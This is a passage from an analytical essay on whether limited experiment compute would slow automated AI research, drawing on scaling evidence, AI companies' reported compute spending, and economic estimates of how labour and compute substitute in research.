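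Small tests can lead researchers to adopt a method that later fails or reject one that would have worked. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said many innovations look good in small runs but not in large ones. A company can catch these failures by testing in stages. Suppose it has 100 ideas and a full test takes 100 units of compute. If it tries all of them at 1 unit each, the best ten at 10 units and the best two at 100, it uses 400 units instead of the 10,000 needed to test every idea fully. But it drops any method that looks poor at 1 unit, so it never learns whether that method would have worked at scale. Testing each idea at several small sizes would help identify methods that improve gradually with scale, but not those that have no effect until models are large.

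It is unclear how often good methods fail their first small test. The published record can't show this because it contains mostly methods that somebody found. Forethought's five interviews, with researchers it knew through its own contacts, can't show it either.

### Data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and better data may explain much of algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the later model Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does much better on benchmarks, though Millidge suspects that Llama 2 contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008.

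*pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that separates the gains from better data from the gains from better model designs. The researchers took a typical published model design and a typical public text collection for various years from 2019 to 2025, and trained different combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score on a set of fairly easy benchmarks 12-fold, while better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together, they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate savings would give 44-fold, so combining improvements again saved much less compute than the individual tests suggested.

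According to the essay, the ratio may be different in large models. Better designs often help by making large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and small runs hardly show this benefit. Better data may be less valuable for large models because they can learn from poor text without losing much capacity for good text.

Filtering has another disadvantage in large runs. Suppose the web supplies 10 trillion tokens and a strict filter keeps 1 trillion. A small run that needs 100 billion tokens can use the filtered text without repetition. A large run that needs 20 trillion has to go through the filtered text 20 times but the unfiltered text only twice, and models learn less from text that is repeated many times. The small test therefore makes strict filtering look better than it is at large scale. Researchers could partly correct for this by shrinking the text collection in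 proportion to the run, but the test would still favor filtering because a small model has less capacity to spare for poor text than a large one.

Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) for the claim that filtering training data helps when compute is low but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Filtering can also change the slope of the scaling curve instead of shifting the whole curve by the same amount. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers filtered training text to keep models from learning about a chosen subject. As intended, the filtered models did worse on that subject than ordinary ones, and the gap widened as compute grew.

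The Pile, a public text collection that mixes web pages with scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, shows the opposite problem. In the experiment on Patel's website, it did worse than an older collection of about 9 billion tokens. The researchers expect the much larger Pile to do better in bigger runs. A company that relied on the small result would have chosen a collection far too small for a frontier model.

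Small experiments on data can therefore mislead researchers in both directions, though the cause in these cases is fairly well understood. If researchers know how much text a future run will need, they can predict when it will have to reuse text. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the essay cites, notes that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by trying them and measuring the results. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than innovations that depend on scale. If so, a company that stopped scaling up its largest training runs could still make progress for a while.

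### Reinforcement learning

The evidence is thinnest for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Today's reasoning models are trained this way on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and Forethought thinks this has probably produced the largest recent jump in capability. It also suspects the method depends strongly on scale, but has found no conclusive evidence.

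Small models may be useless for testing methods that train a model on its own successes, because they may succeed too rarely to learn. If a model solves a type of problem 10% of the time and makes 16 attempts, it has an 81% chance of at least one success. If it solves only one in 10,000, the chance is 0.16%, and almost all of the compute is wasted. An excellent new training method could therefore show no benefit on the weaker model. Similarly, one of the researchers Forethought interviewed said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

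This weakens Davidson's argument less than it seems to, because the small model fails for lack of capability, and Davidson already counts experiments at a fixed capability. A company can also start many tests from the same trained model without repeating the pre-training. With a fixed capability threshold, the first useful experiment takes a lot of compute, but later ones take less.

The critics' argument requires the threshold to rise with the frontier. Some evidence suggests that lessons from weaker models don't carry over fully. Forethought mentions several studies in which reinforcement learning on small models levelled off far below what larger models achieved, and Epoch AI cites work by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve. But a method that reaches a lower plateau on a small model could still be the best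 one for a large model. Nobody has published an equivalent of the LSTM and Transformer curves for reinforcement learning. Producing one would be difficult because the results also depend on earlier pre-training and data selection, and because researchers have no agreed way to measure how well a model generalises to tasks unlike those it was trained on.

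## How AI companies use the compute they save

Small experiments, even informative ones, ease the bottleneck only if companies choose to run more of them. A company that saves compute can instead enlarge its final training run, serve more customers or spend less.

### When a saving raises demand for experiment compute

Suppose researchers test models of a fixed capability, so that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency cuts the compute each experiment needs by 1%. Whether the company then wants more or less experiment compute depends on three numbers:

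- s is compute's share of the cost of research, with labour making up the rest.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between experiments and labour.
- ε is the percentage by which the company increases its research effort when the cost of a unit of effort falls by 1%.

The gain makes research effort s% cheaper, so the company buys εs% more of it. Experiments have also become cheaper relative to labour, so the ratio of experiments to labour rises by σ%. Part of that rise comes from using less labour, and the number of experiments per unit of effort rises by σ(1 − s)%. In total, the company runs σ(1 − s) + εs per cent more experiments, each of which needs 1% less compute. It therefore wants more compute if

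σ(1 − s) + εs > 1

This is the standard theory of derived demand, which economists since Alfred Marshall have used to work out demand for an input from demand for the product it helps make. Energy economists such as Harry Saunders have also used production functions to study rebound.

OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so compute's share of the total, s, is 0.59. If σ is 0.7, backfire requires an ε above about 1.2. With an ε of 2, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the compute the company wants by 0.46%, and with an ε of 0.5 it lowers it by 0.42%. A company with a fixed research budget has an ε of 1, so the same gain would lead it to use 0.12% less compute and spend the savings on staff.

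The threshold depends on what counts as experiment compute. OpenAI reportedly spread its research compute costs over several years, so it may have bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Much of the compute it classified as training may also have been used for experiments.

| Experiment compute in 2024 | s | Threshold for ε at σ = 0 | At σ = 0.7 | At σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, as reported | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
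| $2 billion | 0.74 | 1.35 | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| $4.5 billion, everything except final runs | 0.87 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.84 |

When compute dominates the cost of research, the threshold is close to 1 and σ hardly matters. Salaries don't include the stock that AI companies give their staff, and counting it would lower s further.

σ also stops mattering if algorithmic progress makes AI labour cheaper at the same rate as experiments. The company then has no reason to replace one with the other, and backfire only needs ε to be above 1. Nobody seems to have measured ε for an AI company. It is probably higher in a close race, where a company gains more from faster research.

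The condition reverses if researchers need near-frontier experiments. Algorithmic gains don't reduce the compute each of these experiments needs, but a 1% larger frontier run increases it by 1%. The company then runs fewer experiments, and it wants more experiment compute only if σ(1 − s) + εs is below 1. With an ε of 0.5, a company that would use 0.42% less experiment compute after an efficiency gain would use 0.42% more after enlarging its frontier run. Growing demand for experiment compute could therefore mean either that companies run many more experiments when each needs less compute, or that they cut back only a little when each needs more.

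### When chips are the limit

This condition assumes that a company can buy or give up compute at the going price. In 2026, Anthropic couldn't buy as much as it wanted. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It also described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

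A company in that position reuses every chip it saves and only has to decide how to divide them. The condition above determines whether its researchers ask for more chips or give some back. For them, the price of a chip is what it could earn elsewhere in the company.

Over several years, a company can respond to an efficiency gain by ordering more or fewer chips. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026. An efficiency gain may therefore affect a company's total compute only a year or two later, which makes it hard to match specific gains to changes in compute.

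### OpenAI's spending in 2024

OpenAI's reported 2024 figures are the best-known evidence on how a leading company divides its compute. They come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, the documents list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the research cost over two years. On that assumption, OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and spent a total of $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D).

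OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute labeled as training, three times the amount labeled as research. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 cost only about $500 million. The most expensive run was probably for GPT-4.5, a very large model released in early 2025. Multiplying the low ends of Epoch AI's estimates for that run's chip count, training time and hourly price gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than half of the $3 billion.

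OpenAI must therefore have counted other work as training, probably including large test runs and models it never released. Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI separated the two categories, so it combines them.

How severe the experiment bottleneck looks depends heavily on how much of OpenAI's compute went to research. If research compute was a third of training compute, OpenAI could afford 33 experiments, each costing 1% of its training spending. If it spent $500 million on final runs and the other $4.5 billion on experiments, it could afford 900 experiments, each costing 1% of what it spent on final runs. The true number is probably lower than 900, because some of the $4.5 billion went to producing synthetic data and other work that doesn't test ideas.

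OpenAI isn't unusual in spending a minority of its R&D compute budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before selling shares. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, although OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either company.

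Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Much of MiniMax's higher share for final runs comes from its video models. Without the video models' final runs, the share would be at least 12.2%. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

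These are shares of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because researchers wait between runs and some jobs fail. If a dollar of chips did twice as much computation in a final run as in an experiment, the 10% of spending that goes to final runs would pay for about 18% of the computation, still leaving more than 80% for other research and development.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

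OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest known case of a company using an efficiency gain to make a final training run smaller. It was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

The saving came from post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model after it has learned from a large body of text (pre-training). Until recently, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more out of post-training by teaching models to reason in steps. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by roughly 90%. In its illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million,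 while post-training still costs $2 million.

OpenAI could have used the saving to reach a higher capability by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't do this because it lacked the compute or time for the necessary experiments, or lacked the post-training data. Each experiment on a larger model would also have used more compute, because researchers have to run the model many times on practice tasks. OpenAI couldn't easily wait, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

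OpenAI doesn't seem to have saved any compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and concludes that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The $9 billion is a projection from press reports, but later accounts suggest it was, if anything, too low. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending that year went to Microsoft, which mainly supplies it with computing.

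This case supports Davidson's view that efficiency gains can leave more compute for experiments. It also supports the sceptics, because a shortage of experiments apparently kept OpenAI from using its best methods on its largest model. Both conclusions depend on Epoch AI's reconstruction of decisions that OpenAI hasn't explained. OpenAI may also have wanted a smaller model because it is cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could have made one by distilling a larger model.

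Epoch AI expected the smaller run to be a temporary exception. It cites an estimate that companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would catch up in eight months, and any further growth would considerably enlarge the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If that is right, OpenAI only delayed the larger run until it knew how to make good use of it.

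### Experiment compute and the growth of frontier runs

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computing capacity used at the end of each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, which rose 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, or 16- to 25-fold over two years, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If OpenAI had always given experiments the same share of its compute, and its largest run had followed this trend, the number of near-frontier experiments it could run would have stayed about the same or fallen by up to a third.

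But the share going to R&D fell. It was roughly three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, as more chips went to serving customers. OpenAI's R&D compute therefore grew about threefold in 2025, while its total capacity grew four and a half times. What this meant for experiments depends on the frontier run:

- If the run grew four- to fivefold, as the trend suggests, OpenAI could run about 25 to 40% fewer near-frontier experiments.
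- If OpenAI trained nothing larger than GPT-4.5 that year, it could run three times as many.
- At a fixed capability, with algorithmic efficiency also tripling, it could run about nine times as many.

These estimates are rough because they combine year-end capacity with full-year spending. They also assume that experiments' share of R&D compute didn't change.

Epoch AI noticed a similar gap between the largest models and the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. If the training compute of the largest runs had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased about 56-fold in that time. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform smaller ones from competitors. Companies' total compute grew by much more than threefold over this period, so if researchers only need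 to test ideas near the scale of the best models, experiments near that scale probably became far more plentiful.

Companies can also change their frontier runs for other reasons. Anthropic, for example, delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

### How companies divide compute between research and customers

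On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The accounts in it give newer evidence of how an AI company splits its compute, though Tom's Hardware had to estimate part of the split.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | R&D share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Epoch AI |
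| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion | at least 51% | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, 2025, from press reports | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | at least 66% | Tom's Hardware |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Epoch AI |

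Among the two largest companies, OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its compute to R&D in 2025, while Anthropic's R&D share rose between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Their shares aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to serve its models, while OpenAI's figures probably leave out the compute Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks including this compute might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, which would bring its 2025 R&D share closer to 40%. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, developers may not be able to move such compute to research.

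Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, while its compute spending grew about fivefold on R&D and only 2.3-fold on serving customers. If serving had still required as much compute per dollar of revenue as in 2025, it would have cost $14.3 billion, more than Anthropic's whole compute bill of $8.95 billion. Anthropic could give more compute to R&D because it earned much more from each dollar it spent on serving.

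More efficient models probably explain some of that improvement. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through better efficiency and lower prices. That release came after the period these accounts cover, but earlier models may have brought similar savings. Customers may also have paid more for better models or bought more high-margin products. The accounts don't separate these causes.

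Research at Anthropic also competes with paying customers for compute. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of serving compute brought in $6.84 of revenue, up from $1.14 a year earlier, and Anthropic says customers wanted more than it could supply. It still kept at least two thirds of its compute for R&D, so it must expect that work to be very valuable. We can't calculate exactly how valuable, because an additional dollar of serving compute might have earned less than the average one.

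SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rents part of its compute to a competitor. In a share filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX describes training its Grok 5 model in one of its data centres and renting capacity there and in another to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI reports that the deal included all of one data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. That was roughly half of the compute xAI used at the end of 2025. SpaceX was adding chips at the same time, so its own researchers didn't necessarily end up with fewer, but they could have had many more.

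### Experiments and AI labour

R&D compute also includes the compute that AI companies use to run their own models as research assistants. In the research equation, this is part of labour (L), not experiment compute (K_res). Anthropic's $5.93 billion covers training, experiments and staff use of Claude, and Tom's Hardware doesn't estimate how much went to each.

The distinction between R&D compute and experiment compute is becoming more important as researchers use coding agents more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Epoch AI's summary doesn't give the starting level, but if it were 0.1% of the R&D compute budget, agent use would exceed 10% of a fixed budget within seven months. Growth this fast can't last long, but R&D compute could still rise quickly while experiments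 receive little of the increase.

Efficiency gains may also increase AI labour more than experiments. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold. If experiment capacity grew only as fast as raw compute, a company that kept the same split of chips between AI labour and experiments could run nearly 1.8 times as much AI labour per experiment as a year before. This matches the concern in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion that AI labour might become cheaper faster than experiments do.

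### Revenue, capital and efficiency

AI companies haven't used efficiency gains to spend less on compute. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure tripled to $7.33 billion in 2025 and exceeded that amount in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's total R&D expenses, including pay, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to accounts first published in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

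Backfire would produce this pattern, but so would growing revenue and cheap capital. Epoch AI attributes Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute purchases to their rapidly growing revenue and funding. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131 billion of it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company with that much cash can buy every chip its suppliers offer, even if its algorithms haven't improved.

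Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Anthropic's compute spending fell from 251% of sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic credits better models, which it says made its technology faster and more efficient to develop and serve. But its compute spending rose about sixfold over the same period. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that second-quarter revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier, while compute costs rose 300%. Sales growth alone can lower the ratio this steeply, even if each task takes as much compute as before.

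However, we can't simply subtract the effect of revenue, because better algorithms may have caused some of the growth in sales, and the chips those sales paid for would count as part of the rebound. To measure that part, we would need to know how much Anthropic would have sold with less efficient models, which its accounts don't show.

The shortage of compute limits what companies can do with their money. In 2026, Anthropic was paying higher prices to get compute at short notice, and Epoch AI found that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so for now they can grow by taking a larger share. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute, and each year their compute quadruples while the world's supply triples, so their share reaches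 about 80% within five years.

After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that to keep compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If investment grew more slowly, researchers would depend more on reducing the compute each experiment uses, or on diverting chips from serving customers and from final training runs.

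## What company data say about the elasticity between labour and compute

Companies' past spending may show how easily labour can replace experiment compute. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company buys much more compute per employee if it can easily substitute one for the other, but only a little more if it needs the two in nearly fixed proportions. Earlier writers relied on manufacturing figures for this elasticity, σ. Whitfill and Wu used company spending to estimate it for AI research itself, and got two opposite answers from the same data.

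### The model and the data

Whitfill and Wu assume that a company decides how much research effort it wants and then buys the cheapest combination of experiment compute and staff that provides it. If research follows the CES formula, the cheapest combination satisfies

ln(K_res/H) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

H is the number of employees, which equals L here because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025. The slope from a regression of log compute per employee on log relative wages gives σ. Each company has its own constant, so only changes within a company over time affect the estimate.

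In a second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, E, and each experiment costs p·K_tra/x. The equation becomes

ln(K_res/H) = σ·ln(w/p) + (1 − σ)·ln K_tra + constant

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 company-years, although these periods add up to 25. None of the companies publishes all the data required for the equations, so the researchers combined several sources.

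| Quantity | Source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from the data company PitchBook | Includes staff who do no research |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports | Assumes salary is always 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | Rental rates for the chips each company probably used | Involves guesswork about the mix of chips |
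| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up for each year | Repeats the previous year's figure if a company released no major model |
| Experiment compute | One third of training compute | Applies OpenAI's reported ratio for 2024 to every company and year |

### Two opposite estimates

With raw compute as the input, σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The estimate falls to −0.10 when the input is near-frontier experiments instead. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

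| Sample or method | Company-years | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Using local wages | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu also simulated random mistakes in their data, based on how much they trusted each source. This raised the standard errors of the main estimates to 0.66 and 0.42, and the two estimates are still on opposite sides of 1. But the usual formulas for standard errors are unreliable with only four companies, and the estimate for raw compute since 2020 is too imprecise to rule out a σ below 1.

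Something else, such as more productive researchers, could have raised both wages and compute per employee. To address this, the estimate in the last row uses only the changes in relative wages that local pay for skilled workers can predict. But local pay probably rose over the same decade as AI investment, so this method may not separate the effect of prices from the effects of everything else that was growing.

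A simplified example shows how one dataset can support opposite conclusions about the elasticity between labour and compute. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company's staff grows tenfold, and its experiment compute and training compute each grow 1,000-fold.

The company's compute per employee has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages, so σ for raw compute is 2. But the company can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, because the compute used in a frontier run has grown as fast as its compute for experiments. It can run a tenth as many of these experiments per employee, and each costs 100 times as much relative to wages, so σ for near-frontier experiments is 0.5.

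In both calculations, spending on compute grew ten times as much as spending on staff. This shift is consistent with compute being able to replace labour if the input is raw compute, which was getting cheaper. If the input is near-frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive, the shift is consistent with the company being unable to do without them.

Choosing between the two estimates therefore means taking a side in the disagreement about absorption. The first is appropriate if useful experiments can stay the same size, and the second if they must grow with the frontier run. We can't use the regressions to decide which is true, because each regression assumes one of these answers.

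An intermediate assumption doesn't give an intermediate estimate of σ. Barnett's figures suggested that the compute behind a typical innovation grew about two thirds as fast as the frontier run on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, each experiment in the example would need 100 times as much compute as before, and the company could run ten times as many experiments. Experiments per employee would stay the same even though each cost ten times as much relative to wages, so σ would be zero. If the compute needed per experiment grew only half as fast as the frontier run on the same scale, σ would be −1, which the model doesn't allow.

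In their first post of the results, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to pick one, and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ. They acknowledged that this argument wasn't conclusive, because both versions could be wrong. In their paper, they repeat the argument but say it isn't obvious which version is correct.

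### The assumed ratio of experiments to training

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio was different but constant, their estimate of σ would still hold, because multiplying experiment compute by, say, nine in every year changes only the constant in the equation. A ratio that changed over time would affect the estimate a great deal. The table keeps the example's prices, staff and training compute, and varies only experiment compute.

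| Ratio of experiment to training compute | Growth of experiment compute | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | 10,000× | 3 | 0 |
| Stays the same | 1,000× | 2 | 0.5 |
| Falls to a tenth | 100× | 1 | 1 |

If the ratio fell to a tenth, the two versions would agree. Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong, because they in effect assumed a constant number of near-frontier experiments. The sceptics' argument depends on what happened to that number.

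Later evidence suggests that the ratio of other R&D spending to spending on final training runs varies between companies. The shares that Denain and Wu found imply a ratio of about 9 at OpenAI, 7 at Z.ai and 3.4 at MiniMax. But these figures cover about a year for each company, so they don't show a trend.

The assumption causes a further problem in the second regression, where training compute appears on both sides. Replacing K_res with K_tra/3 and rearranging gives

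ln H = constant − σ·ln(w/p) + b·ln K_tra

where b is 1 minus the regression's coefficient on training compute. This equation contains no information about experiments. It measures how staff numbers vary with relative wages at a given level of training compute, and an estimate of −0.10 means that they hardly vary at all. The second regression explains 98% of the variation in its data, but that is unsurprising when the same variable is on both sides.

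In the model, b has to equal σ, but Whitfill and Wu didn't impose this condition and took σ only from the coefficient on relative wages. If b were also about −0.10, companies would have employed slightly fewer people as their training compute grew. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in their data, staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled each year from 2022 to 2024. Relative wages can't explain that growth, because with such a small coefficient, even a tenfold rise in relative wages would go with only 27% more staff. So b must be well above zero, and the two parts of the equation imply different values of σ.

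The companies' hiring supports the same conclusion. If researchers and near-frontier experiments were perfect complements (σ = 0), a company whose number of experiments never changed would have no reason to hire more researchers. These companies hired very quickly, so either they could run more useful experiments than assumed in the data, or σ is above zero.

Suppose a company doubles its staff each year while the cost of a near-frontier experiment triples relative to wages. If the number of experiments stays constant and b equals σ, the equation gives a σ of 0.63. Labour and experiments would still be complements, but with equal weights, unlimited labour could raise research effort about 3.3-fold, whereas extra labour would add nothing if σ were zero.

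The problem also undermines the argument for preferring the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu calculated experiment compute from training compute, so adding training compute to the regression was likely to change σ whichever version is correct.

### Adding algorithmic efficiency to the price of compute

The estimate for raw compute also ignores algorithmic progress, which lowers the price of effective compute to p/A. After Davidson's objection, Whitfill accounted for this by assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months, which gave a revised estimate of 0.89 (standard error 0.10). Whitfill and Wu report the same result as a robustness check and call it qualitatively similar to their main estimate, although it implies that labour and compute are mild complements rather than substitutes.

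The correction seems to be incomplete. The formula Whitfill gave in the discussion includes A in the price of compute but not in the quantity. If effective compute is the input, the full equation is

ln(A·K_res/H) = σ·ln(w·A/p) + constant

Suppose efficiency rises 100-fold in the earlier example. The price of effective compute then falls 1,000-fold relative to wages. Comparing this fall with the 100-fold rise in physical compute per employee gives a σ of 0.67. But effective compute per employee rises 10,000-fold, which gives a σ of 1.33.

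The full correction can't make labour and compute complements in these companies' data, because efficiency doesn't change what the companies spent. Each unit of effective compute costs less, but the same chips supply more of it, so total spending stays the same. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on an input that is getting cheaper, the model implies that σ is above 1. Assuming that prices and compute per employee grew steadily, the two published estimates imply that a full correction would give a σ of roughly 1.5.

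Davidson's point therefore weakens the evidence that labour and compute are substitutes but doesn't reverse it. The near-frontier version needs no correction, because A cancels out of the number of experiments.

### Understated compute and the cost of hiring

Another commenter noted that the data greatly understate how much compute companies use. The implied cost of OpenAI's research compute is about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Epoch AI's list covers only released models, so it leaves out most of what a company runs.

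Whitfill replied that the understatement doesn't bias σ as long as it is unrelated to relative prices. This is correct, but the understatement may well have grown over the decade as chips became cheaper and companies ran more experiments that they never published. If the data in the example captured a third of the compute at the start and a thirtieth at the end, compute actually grew 10,000-fold, and σ for raw compute is 3 instead of 2.

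Wages may also understate what it costs to add researchers. One commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it 1.18-fold. If σ is 1, a cost-minimising company with those returns would spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on chips. By its reported figures, OpenAI spent only 0.7 times as much on researchers as on chips in 2024.

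The guesses may be wrong, but there are other explanations. A company growing very fast has to train and manage its new staff, and most of their pay may be in shares whose value has soared. Some companies get chips through partnerships with cloud providers and may not pay market prices. Companies may also buy chips to serve customers or to prepare for automated research. Whitfill agreed that hiring costs and bulk discounts could bias the estimate.

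If the full cost of an employee had doubled relative to the wage over the period in the example, the relative price of labour would have risen 20-fold instead of tenfold, and σ for raw compute would be about 1.5 instead of 2. The errors in wages and in compute bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

Like the manufacturing estimates, the company estimates provide little evidence about how well faster or smarter AI researchers could replace compute. Whitfill also suggested that σ might change as labour becomes abundant. If σ started above 1 and later fell below 1, progress could accelerate for a while and then stall.

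### Returns to research at OpenAI

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used company data for a different calculation in their 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimated the returns to research, r. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, then

r = g_A / [s·g_K + (1 − s)·g_L]

The g terms are the growth rates of efficiency, compute and staff, and s is compute's share of research spending. The spending shares serve as weights because a company that minimises costs spends on each input in proportion to its contribution.

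The calculation uses growth rates, in log units per year, of 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff at OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT, and 1.1 for efficiency. It sets s to 0.67, midway between 0.59, from OpenAI's reported budget, and 0.75, after adjusting for stock given to staff and a broader range of R&D costs. These values imply that research effort grew at about 1.15 and that r is 0.96.

That value of r is almost exactly 1, the threshold for an explosion, but it assumes that compute grows along with labour. If physical compute is fixed and σ is 1, the only input that can grow is labour, which accounts for a third of research effort. Ho and Whitfill therefore cut r to a third of its value, or about 0.32. Doubling AI labour would then raise algorithmic efficiency by only about 25%, too little to sustain acceleration.

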